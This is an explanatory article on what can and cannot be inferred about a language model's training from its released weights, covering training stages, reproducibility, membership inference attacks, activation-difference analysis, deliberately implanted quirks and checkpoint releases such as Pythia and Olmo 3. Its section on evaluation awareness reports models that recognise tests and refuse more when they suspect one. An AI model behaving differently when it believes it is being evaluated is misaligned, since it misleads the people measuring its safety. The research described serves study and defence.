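# Inferring how an AI model was trained from a single released checkpoint

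## What is a released checkpoint, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the next. Training changes the weights step by step, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A company or institute that releases an "open-weight" model usually publishes only the final checkpoint. Outside researchers can run it, test it and examine its internals, but many of their questions are about the weeks or months before it existed, such as when a behaviour appeared, which part of the training caused it, and whether a second attempt would give the same result. A final checkpoint normally comes without the model's training history, which is the sequence of states the model passed through, along with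 the data and settings that moved it from one to the next. A few projects, chiefly Pythia and OLMo, also publish intermediate checkpoints.

### How a model gets its weights

Training starts from random numbers. At each step the training program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and works out for every weight the direction in which a small change would have reduced the error. It then moves the weights in that direction. In the simplest version of the method, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

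θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, ∇L for the slope of the error on the current batch, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Developers usually raise the learning rate quickly at the start of a run and lower it towards zero at the end. A further number, the seed, fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order in which the model meets its data.

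The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, and post-training, which turns it into something people can use. Developers now divide training into more stages than these two. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete case, the Allen Institute for AI's reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and the figures below come from that paper. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

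| Stage | What the model does | Scale in Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learns to predict text from a broad corpus | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text; about 45 days |
| Midtraining | Continues on a smaller, selected mix rich in maths, code and question answering | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each |
| Long-context extension | Learns to handle long documents | 100 billion tokens |
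| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Imitates example responses | Four learning rates, side by side, for 36 hours |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Learns to favour one response of a pair over the other | About 18 hours for each sweep of learning rates |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Writes answers, which an automatic check scores; high-scoring answers become more likely | About 5 days, then 21 more for the successor, Olmo 3.1 |

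The run branched at several stages. The team merged the weights of its two midtraining runs, compared the SFT candidates before going on, and extended only its best reinforcement-learning run to make Olmo 3.1. Such choices also shape a model, because a team that keeps the candidate with the best test scores lets those tests influence the weights, even if no training step used them. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare for post-training, so a habit that looks like the product of SFT may have begun before SFT.

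### Why the weights do not fix their own history

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as a single operation applied again and again to the initial weights, with an extra term for everything random along the way. Separating the ingredients gives

θ_final = F(θ₀, D, π, R, ξ)

Here θ₀ is the set of initial weights, D the data, π the order of the data, R the recipe (the network's design, the learning rates, and the stages and their order) and ξ the hardware noise. The seed fixes θ₀ and π but not ξ. This noise arises because graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in an order that varies between runs, which slightly changes the rounding.

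Even a tiny amount of that noise can lead to a different finished model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of only 0.003% in the output of one such operation. When they changed a single initial weight of a small image classifier by the smallest amount the machine can represent, the finished models varied nearly as much as they would with every source of randomness present. Engineers can suppress the noise within limits. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but an exact match across processor types or software versions is not generally guaranteed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, retrained a one-billion-weight language model from the same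 seed and starting weights and still got clearly different models.

Recovering the training history from θ_final alone requires running F backwards, and F has no unique inverse. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Two runs that start from different arrangements of the same network and receive the same data will end in models that, apart from rounding differences, answer every prompt identically.

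The inexact version matters more in practice. Summers and Dinneen trained their classifier 100 times from different initial weights. Accuracy stayed around 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but any two of the networks disagreed on about 11% of the test images. A researcher could not have used accuracy to work out which initial weights produced which network. There is also no reason to expect a given score to identify one dataset or one sequence of training stages.

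### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, makes a remark like "this is a test" in 6% of its transcripts on a set of safety prompts. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) builds on a study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found such remarks in roughly 3 to 6% of transcripts. Refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in those transcripts than in the others. If a model refuses more because it suspects a test, its safety score overstates how safely it would behave in ordinary use.

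The 6% figure describes how the model behaves now, so the final checkpoint is enough to test it, given a set of prompts and a judge (usually another model) that decides which transcripts count. Bharadwaj and Kirk used 444 prompts with eight transcripts each, 3,552 in all. If every transcript were independent, the 95% interval around 6% would run from about 5.2% to 6.8%, but eight answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the real interval is wider. The judge matters at least as much as the sampling. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that two scoring rubrics agreed on 86 to 91% of the outputs of Olmo 3 base models, but on only 37 to 47% after post-training. More transcripts or a better judge would make the estimate more reliable, and neither requires knowing how the model was made.

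The final checkpoint cannot show **how the behaviour changed during training**. The table shows three invented histories that all end at the same figure.

| History | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Peak, fall and partial return | 1% | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Early and flat | 1% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A developer who wanted to lower the figure would act differently in each case. With the flat history, the obvious place to look is the example responses used in SFT. With the peak and return, DPO had nearly solved the problem, so the developer should look at what reinforcement learning rewarded afterwards. Olmo 3's actual history resembled the second pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk found such remarks in about 1% of the model's reasoning at the end of pretraining, many more during SFT, a sharp drop after DPO and a renewed rise during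 RLVR. They could see this only because the Allen Institute had published the intermediate checkpoints.

Intermediate checkpoints show when the rate of a habit changed, but that doesn't establish which stage caused the change. A causal claim requires comparing the actual run with a hypothetical one in which the stage was missing or different. Suppose that SFT taught the habit, DPO suppressed it without erasing it, and RLVR brought it back. The rate rises during RLVR, but the same RLVR might not produce the habit in a model that had never learned it. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole 6% to either RLVR or SFT alone. When the available evidence isn't enough to separate such effects, the stages are confounded.

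A released checkpoint doesn't show whether the same recipe would produce the same behavior again. Suppose a developer ran the whole recipe five times with different seeds, got models that mention tests in 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6% of transcripts, and released the last one. An account of which training stage raised that model's rate could be correct, but it would be false to say that the recipe yields models that mention tests in 6% of transcripts, because the average is 2.8%. Further runs would be needed to reveal the error, since even a complete history of the released model's run, with every checkpoint and batch of data, covers only one seed.

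### The argument for studying training itself

Most published analysis of language models works from finished weights. Naomi Saphra called this habit "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of that title for the online magazine The Gradient. The essay recounts that Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it lay in, and that the host fed the chick out of something like Christian hospitality. Darwin's study of how parasitic breeding evolves made the host look like a dupe. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, risk a similar mistake when they explain a structure in the final weights without asking how it arose. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they were useful early in training but do nothing by the end.

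Saphra's own example involves text classifiers that colleagues had trained repeatedly from different seeds. The trained models fell into clusters, some of which coped better with unfamiliar inputs. The group suspected that runs had become trapped in separate regions of the space of possible weights, but one cluster might instead have held slower runs that would have joined the better cluster with more training. The final checkpoints were consistent with both explanations. Checkpoints saved during the runs favoured the first, because models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did cross over.

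In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend this from interpretability to AI research as a whole. They write that models are "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and that a science of AI has to study the process. They object to a "fix it in post" mentality, named after the film-makers' phrase for leaving problems to be fixed in editing. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts behind the scenes, which changed the pictures but not the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour at all, instead of why it did X on input Y.

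Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress by three abilities of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, intervening when a run heads somewhere undesirable, and designing a procedure that reliably yields the properties wanted. Researchers can already predict loss, the model's average prediction error, using empirical formulas known as scaling laws, but they have little comparable for biases or safety-relevant behaviour. The paper also distinguishes cause from repeatability when it discusses data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some attribution methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. Both approaches are legitimate, but Biderman and colleagues complain that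 researchers often confuse them.

The paper's best evidence that training history changes conclusions concerns "selective" neurons, which respond to a single category of output and once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work. Later research found that these neurons damage performance, and further work showed that they are left over from an early phase of training. This supports Saphra's worry about vestiges, but the support is limited because researchers found the harm first and then used the training history to explain it. Saphra also concedes that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions.

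### Objections

Biderman and colleagues list four opposing views and answer each. One view is that engineering is enough and nobody needs a theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training have produced systems that keep improving. They accept that this approach has succeeded, but object that a fix found at one scale gives little guidance at the next and that failures come without warning. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to anticipate failures, but a much weaker one to a developer who has the resources to find them by testing.

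Others think theory is hopeless because networks are too complex and training is too random. The paper replies that partial theories, most notably scaling laws, already predict some things, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work on models' internal mechanisms have yielded no insight into their behaviour. But they are criticising attempts to reverse-engineer networks, so their argument would not apply to a theory that linked training data to behaviour without describing any mechanism.

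The most practical objection is that companies are deploying models now, so harms must be addressed before a science of training exists. Biderman and colleagues accept that stopgaps are often necessary and offer their programme as a supplement. They also blame recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), directly on the "fix it in post" attitude, which goes further than their evidence. Brittle safety training shows that the patches are weak, but not that a better understanding of training would have produced stronger ones. The remaining view is that people should hand the research to AI systems and accept whatever reliably gives better models, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. Biderman and colleagues reply that faster optimization is not the same as understanding, and that the failures of the resulting models would be no easier to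 foresee.

### Questions that need no training history

Much useful work falls outside the dispute. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research goals by the access they require. One model that shows a behaviour is enough to prove that the behaviour is possible, even if the model is closed and outsiders can reach it only through a chat window. Open weights are enough for evaluating a model and comparing it with others, because researchers know which version they are testing and can test it without the hidden instructions and filters of a commercial product. Michaelov and colleagues are more cautious about work on internal mechanisms, for which weights are sometimes enough but researchers sometimes also need the data or the training code. Saphra likewise accepts that researchers can use a finished model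 to show that a neuron responds to some property, or that some information is still accessible inside the network.

Researchers can intervene on a model without knowing how it was trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, distinguishes a "developmental" approach, which studies training, from a "pragmatic" one, which looks for whatever helps with a concrete safety task. Its example of the pragmatic approach is evaluation awareness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, so researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that they could use to suppress this awareness, then measured how the model behaved without it. The same technique could show whether the refusals of the model with the 6% rate depend on suspecting a test, whichever of the three histories produced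 the suspicion.

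## What do final weights reveal about how a model was trained?

A model's final weights should retain some evidence of its training, since everything the model knows was learned that way. The simplest way to look for this evidence is extraction, in which a researcher gives the model the opening of a document and checks whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces several paragraphs of an obscure text, the text was almost certainly in the training data, and probably more than once. Biderman and colleagues review studies that found that a model must be trained on a passage repeatedly before it can reproduce it, and that apparent exceptions are often texts that follow a template or a common pattern. But extraction doesn't show when, or in which stage of training, the model was trained on a text, and it only works for passages the model has memorized.

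Researchers can learn much more if they also have the model as it was before its last round of training.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show some odd property. Some repeated false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others gave risky financial advice. For each one, the team ran the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model reads. They then calculated

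δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

where hⱼ is the activation in the middle layer at the j-th token, for the first five tokens of each text. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference still pointed to its subject. When the team translated δ̄ into words, the financial model gave "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a multiple of δ̄ to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

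To measure how much could be inferred about the training from the activation differences, the team gave the results to an investigator, a GPT-5 agent that knew nothing about the fine-tuning and could send five test prompts to the two models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the model organisms. The best investigator without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked on ten models when the team compared them with the base model instead of the chat model from which the fine-tuning had started. The method therefore needs an earlier checkpoint, but not necessarily the immediate predecessor.

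Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by favouring cakes whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ̄ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned model's error on its training material rose. On general text, the error fell in two of the three models tested, as expected if the bias towards cakes was increasing the error there.

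If that explanation is right, broader training should leave a weaker trace, and it did. Adding general web text to the fine-tuning data, even at one part in ten, reduced the trace substantially. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on narrow fine-tuning and is much less useful for ordinary post-training.

Another limit is that the activation difference can reveal what training did to a model without revealing what the training data contained. In one of the 33 cases, earlier researchers had trained a model only on number sequences written by another model that preferred cats, and the trained model picked up that preference. The investigator wrongly concluded that the developers had fine-tuned the model on cat and pet content, but still received full marks because the grading was based on what the model had come to prefer.

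### The same quirk, installed seven ways

If the effect of training doesn't identify the data, it may not identify the method either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters by giving models the same quirk in different ways. They built 61 of these "model organisms" from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were eight false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

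The team used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model through DPO on pairs of responses, imitation of example conversations, or training on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that conveyed the quirk indirectly. Each of these three approaches had a pure version and a version diluted with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh method, which was meant to be more realistic, the team went back to OLMo's checkpoint from before DPO and repeated the whole DPO stage with the quirk in less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs.

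A model that shows a quirk more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the versions trained for each quirk showed it at similar rates. On 435 test prompts, nearly all came within six percentage points of the version with the repeated DPO stage. The team then tried to recover the quirks with four interpretability tools. The table gives the results for the submarine quirk in OLMo using one of these tools, the logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities over words. The team applied it to the difference between each model and its predecessor, and the last column shows how much of the probability fell on words related to the quirk. The table leaves out the versions trained on documents because their quirk was too easy to spot from ordinary output.

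| Training method | Examples seen | Responses mentioning submarines | Probability on quirk-related words, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage repeated with the quirk included | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Added DPO, diluted | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Added DPO, pure | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Example conversations, diluted | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Example conversations, pure | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

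These five models can't be ranked by training method from how often they mention submarines. One saw a thousand times as many examples as another, yet the two behave almost identically. The internal signal, however, varies twentyfold across the models. Repeating the cake experiment with three different data orders changed the scores very little, so the differences are unlikely to come from shuffling. But Szablewski and colleagues could run this check for only one quirk, and the tools work poorly on that quirk.

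The internals therefore carry some information about the method, but identifying the method from them is much harder, because the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model also shifted the scores, even with the method and behaviour held fixed. A weak signal could therefore mean that the developer mixed the quirk into a large training stage, or only that the data came from a different source. Dilution had no consistent effect either, which does not fit well with the finding of Minder and colleagues. This may be partly because dilution in the earlier experiments also weakened what the models learned, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour constant.

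The most consistent pattern was that quirks learned in the repeated DPO stage were harder to identify. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, helped an investigator find the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the model had learned it in that stage. The team also trained 96 "students" to imitate the responses of quirky "teachers" built on the other base model. The students behaved like their teachers, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of teachers trained on example conversations. All the students had learned by imitation, so a trace of the teacher's training method had apparently passed to the student through the teacher's answers alone.

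These are small models with harmless quirks, and the experiment measured how easily tools find a quirk, not how well they identify the training method that produced it. Identifying the method would require a reference collection like this one, built for the same base model, the same behaviour and similar data, as well as the earlier checkpoint. When the team applied the logit lens to the last model in the table without subtracting its predecessor, the 68.7% fell to about 0.001%.

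### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model cannot recite it. The simplest version measures the model's average error on the text and classifies the text as a member of the training data if the error is below some threshold. Predictable prose gets a low error whether or not the model has seen it, so other versions correct for difficulty, for example by dividing the error by the text's compressed size. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher membership score to a randomly chosen member than to a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

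Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five such tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, whose training data is public. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. Pythia was trained on a huge amount of text, with about one pass through it, which leaves little trace of any single document. On Pythia's intermediate checkpoints, the tests worked best a few thousand steps into training and then got steadily worse for most of the models, even when the text being tested was always text the model had just been trained on. In a separate set of models trained on their data several times, the tests did better with each additional pass.

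Members and non-members also overlapped. In the average Wikipedia article supposedly absent from Pythia's training data, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data. Overlap can't fully explain the tests' weak results, since it was highest for GitHub, where they worked best, but it does make membership hard to define for text. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in documents Pythia was trained on, the tests classed them as unseen with high confidence. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly edited copy can still contain the sensitive information while no longer counting as a member.

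Some earlier studies had reported much better results, mostly because of how they chose their test cases. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after January 2023 as non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a program that only counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the members with a false-alarm rate of 5% because it had learned to date the articles.

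Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from intermediate checkpoints. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training, so text from just before a given step is like text from just after it, except that the checkpoint saved at that step was trained only on the earlier text. The team used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Programs without access to the model now scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published membership tests, run on five sizes of Pythia, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance. Pythia's final checkpoint would not have worked for this comparison, because by then the model had been trained on all the data at least once.

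Near-chance results might mean that the weights hold no usable evidence, or that the tests are too weak to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that weak tests were part of the problem. They used LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset. For any text x, about half of the reference models have seen it, so the attacker can estimate what error to expect in each case and compare the target model's error ℓ with both:

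Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

With 128 reference models, this method clearly beat chance on language models of up to a billion weights. Under realistic conditions, though, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, which fits what Duan and colleagues found about repetition. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models for the study. To use the method, an outsider with only a final checkpoint would need to know the model's design, training settings and kind of training data, and then pay to train 128 similar models.

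A test that beats chance can still be of little use if few of the candidate texts were in the training data. One test tried by Wang and colleagues identified 2.5% of the members of the smallest Pythia model's training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best such result in their study. If an investigator used it on 10,000 texts, of which 100 were members, it would flag two or three members and about 99 non-members. LiRA has a similar weakness. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that when members are rare and the model generalizes well, the share of LiRA's positive results that are correct drops well below its earlier near-perfect level. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by how likely they seem to be members.

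### Which examples caused a behaviour?

Data attribution needs a known training set. In the notation used earlier, a training run is F(θ₀, D, π, R, ξ), where D is the data and π its order. Let g be a measure of the behaviour, such as how often the model gives out a certain phone number. Leaving one example z out of the data changes g by

Δ = g(F(θ₀, D, π, R, ξ)) − g(F(θ₀, D without z, π, R, ξ))

A developer deciding whether to drop z from the next dataset should use the average of Δ over many seeds, because the next run will have a different seed. Explaining why this particular model gives out the number requires Δ for the initial weights, data order and noise of the run that produced it.

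A web page's average effect across data orders can differ greatly from its effect on a particular model. Suppose that a page raises the rate by 20 percentage points if it falls in the last tenth of the data order, and has no lasting effect anywhere else. Its average effect is 2 points, but its effect on any actual model is either 20 points or zero. Position does matter in practice. Biderman and colleagues report that data used later in training has more influence on the model, and Hayes and colleagues found that later examples tended to be easier to detect with LiRA.

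The final weights don't record the data order, so even a researcher who has the weights and the full dataset can answer only the developer's question, and only by retraining the model or approximating retraining. LiRA's reference models are in effect a large retraining experiment that shows how a model's error on a text changes, on average, when the text is in the training data.

### Features that training did not put there for a reason

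Training can produce structures that aren't useful. The class-selective neurons described earlier, for example, turned out to be harmful leftovers from early training.

A more basic mistake is to attribute to training something that was there before it started. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features, are a standard tool for studying what a language model represents. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which both tools gave plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. This may be because some of the input's structure passes through a random network intact, and people are good at finding meaning in the output.

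Outsiders can guard against this error without the developer's help. If the network's design is public, they can fill a copy with random weights, run the same analysis on it, and discount whatever appears in both. The copy won't match the real model's starting point, but it shows what the analysis finds in an untrained network. Controlling for leftovers from early training is harder, because a partly trained network has to come from a real training run.

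### Models that no run produced

All of this assumes that the released weights are the last point on some path through training. Sometimes there is no such path. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, describe how the Allen Institute for AI made the base model of OLMo 2 1B. After one long pretraining stage, the institute ran the midtraining stage three times from the same point and averaged the results, weight by weight:

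θ_released = (θ_A + θ_B + θ_C) / 3

No training step produced the averaged weights, so a complete set of checkpoints from all three runs would still not include the released model. Developers call averaging the weights "model souping". The institute did something similar with the two midtraining runs of Olmo 3.

The average can also behave differently from every model that went into it, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by the product of two weights, a and b. If one training run ends at a = 2, b = 0 and another at a = 0, b = 2, both networks always output zero. Their average has a = 1 and b = 1, so it returns the input unchanged. Developers average runs that share most of their training, which should make such differences much smaller. Ashoff and Rodu found that OLMo 2's midtraining checkpoints organized word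 meanings differently while the learning rate was high, but that these structures converged as it fell to zero.

The weights of the three midtraining runs cannot be recovered from the released average. Each released weight is the mean of three numbers, and infinitely many sets of three numbers have the same mean. If a behaviour appeared in only one run and survived the averaging, no one could tell from the final weights alone which run it came from, or even that there had been three runs.

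## Which projects publish intermediate checkpoints, and how far can those be trusted?

Researchers can use intermediate checkpoints to follow a behaviour through training, but how much they can see depends on how often and in which stages the developer saved the model, and on whether the developer trained it more than once.

Pythia was designed for this kind of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints of the least-documented model in each family available at the time, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM, two for OPT and one for GPT-2. They then trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Every model used the same amount of text per step, so all of them had trained on 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000. The team also trained a second copy of the series on data without near-duplicates,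 and published a tool that rebuilds every batch.

The table compares Pythia with other releases. Its entries for Stanford's GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-weight OLMo models come mainly from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several of these families. *OLMo 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes that family's data and code. In the launch post for *SmolLM3*, a smaller model, Hugging Face links to the exact proportions of the training data and promises logs and intermediate checkpoints.

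| Release | Weights | Published checkpoints | Separate runs | Stages covered | Data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124 million | Steps 0 to 400,000, some only 10 steps apart at the start | Five seeds | Pretraining | Public corpus |
| Pythia | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model: step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 | One per size and dataset | Pretraining | Data and its order public |
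| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 267 for the 1B model; six during post-training, plus the final one, for 7B Instruct | For 1B, one pretraining run and three midtraining runs | Pretraining to post-training | Data and code public |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | For 7B pretraining, step 0, then step 1,000 onwards; for 32B RLVR, steps 50 to 2,300 | One pretraining run per size; two midtraining runs for 32B | All stages | Data, code and logs public, but not the RLVR answers |
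| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 40,000 steps apart in pretraining | One | Pretraining and later stages | Data proportions public |

MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, which repeat a recipe with different seeds, also publish intermediate checkpoints, as does the LLM360 project for its Amber and Crystal models. Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and the Apertus models as fully open, by which they mean that the training data is published as well as the weights.

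The number of checkpoints can give a false idea of how closely they are spaced. Ashoff and Rodu report that Ai2 saved OLMo 2 1B at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 checkpoints. But pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens at about 2.1 million tokens a step, or about 1.9 million steps, so publishing a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have required about 1,900 of them. A later Ai2 release, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, lists the early checkpoints in the original collection, which are 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) apart.

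### What the Olmo 3 release contains

Olmo 3 has the fullest public record of any model in the table. Ettinger and colleagues call it the "model flow", meaning everything that went into the model from the first training step to the last. For the base model, it includes the intermediate checkpoints, the exact mix of text used in each stage, and the larger pools the team drew those mixes from: 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for long documents. For post-training, it includes the example responses, the preference pairs and the reinforcement-learning prompts. Ai2 also published the training logs and its code for training, data cleaning and evaluation.

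The flow also branches, with one branch leading to the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and another to Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning. In a third, RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning to the base model without first using SFT or DPO. Ettinger and colleagues released separate series of RL-Zero checkpoints for maths, code, instruction following and general chat. Researchers can use these to study how reinforcement learning changes a model whose earlier training data is all public.

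Some series of checkpoints have breaks where the developer averaged the weights of several models. According to the model card *olmo_3_1025_7b* on Hugging Face, Ai2 did no averaging for the 7-billion-weight base model but did two rounds for the 32-billion-weight one. It averaged two midtraining runs before the long-context stage, then averaged four checkpoints to produce the final base model. The first average scored 2.9 points higher in maths than one of its source runs and 1.6 points higher than the other. A graph of the larger model's scores would therefore show a jump where no training took place. The 7-billion-weight model is the safer choice for anyone tracing a base model's development.

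### Gaps in the record

Olmo 3 7B has no published checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. That gap is less than a thousandth of its 1.4 million pretraining steps, but the model changes a lot during it. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested whether models prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, this preference began to grow before the model had seen 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Olmo 3 7B processed about 4.2 million tokens a step, so it had seen 100 million tokens by around step 24 and about 4.2 billion by the checkpoint at step 1,000.

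This gap in the checkpoints may be the only reason Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe three phases in Pythia but two in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The three phases in Pythia are a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau. They write that Olmo 3 appears to follow the same course, but in an appendix they combine the flat start and the rise into one phase for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

Post-training has a different gap. Bharadwaj and Kirk found only one released checkpoint for the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B. A researcher can compare the model before and after DPO, but cannot tell whether a behaviour fell steadily, vanished in the first few hundred steps, or rose before it fell. Reinforcement learning is better covered, and Bharadwaj and Kirk tested ten checkpoints from it.

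However, Ai2 did not release the RLVR rollouts, which are the answers the model generated and was scored on during reinforcement learning. The SFT and DPO examples are fixed before training, so anyone can search them for a habit and count how often it occurs. In RLVR, the answers are generated during training, so the published prompts are only part of each training example. A researcher could generate and score new answers from a saved checkpoint to see roughly what the training rewarded at that point, but these would not be the answers used to update the weights.

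SmolLM3's checkpoints are so far apart that a behaviour could appear and disappear within 40,000 steps without showing up in any of them. The four RL-Zero series are limited to tasks in which the model writes an answer and receives a score. They don't directly show how reinforcement learning shapes an agent that works on one task for hours, although Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, wrote in a post launching the model that the whole industry had rebuilt its training in 2025 around reasoning and agentic tasks.

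Even a complete set of checkpoints would leave out the history of the training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the datasets and models behind several open releases and found 329 of them upstream of Olmo 3 Think, in chains up to eight links long. The search relied on public documentation, so the true number may be higher. Some of these sources are models that outsiders know little about. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning examples for Olmo 3's midtraining. In the safety-related data that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses and Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses for DPO. Qwen's developer has not released the base version of Qwen3 32B. Researchers can read all the text these models contributed, but they often cannot trace an odd pattern in it any further back.

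### Filling gaps by rerunning

Ai2 filled some of the gaps between OLMo 2 1B's early checkpoints by rerunning the first 37,000 steps from the original starting weights and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It warns that the rerun checkpoints are not identical to the originals, because training is not fully deterministic, and suggests comparing the two at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where both versions exist.

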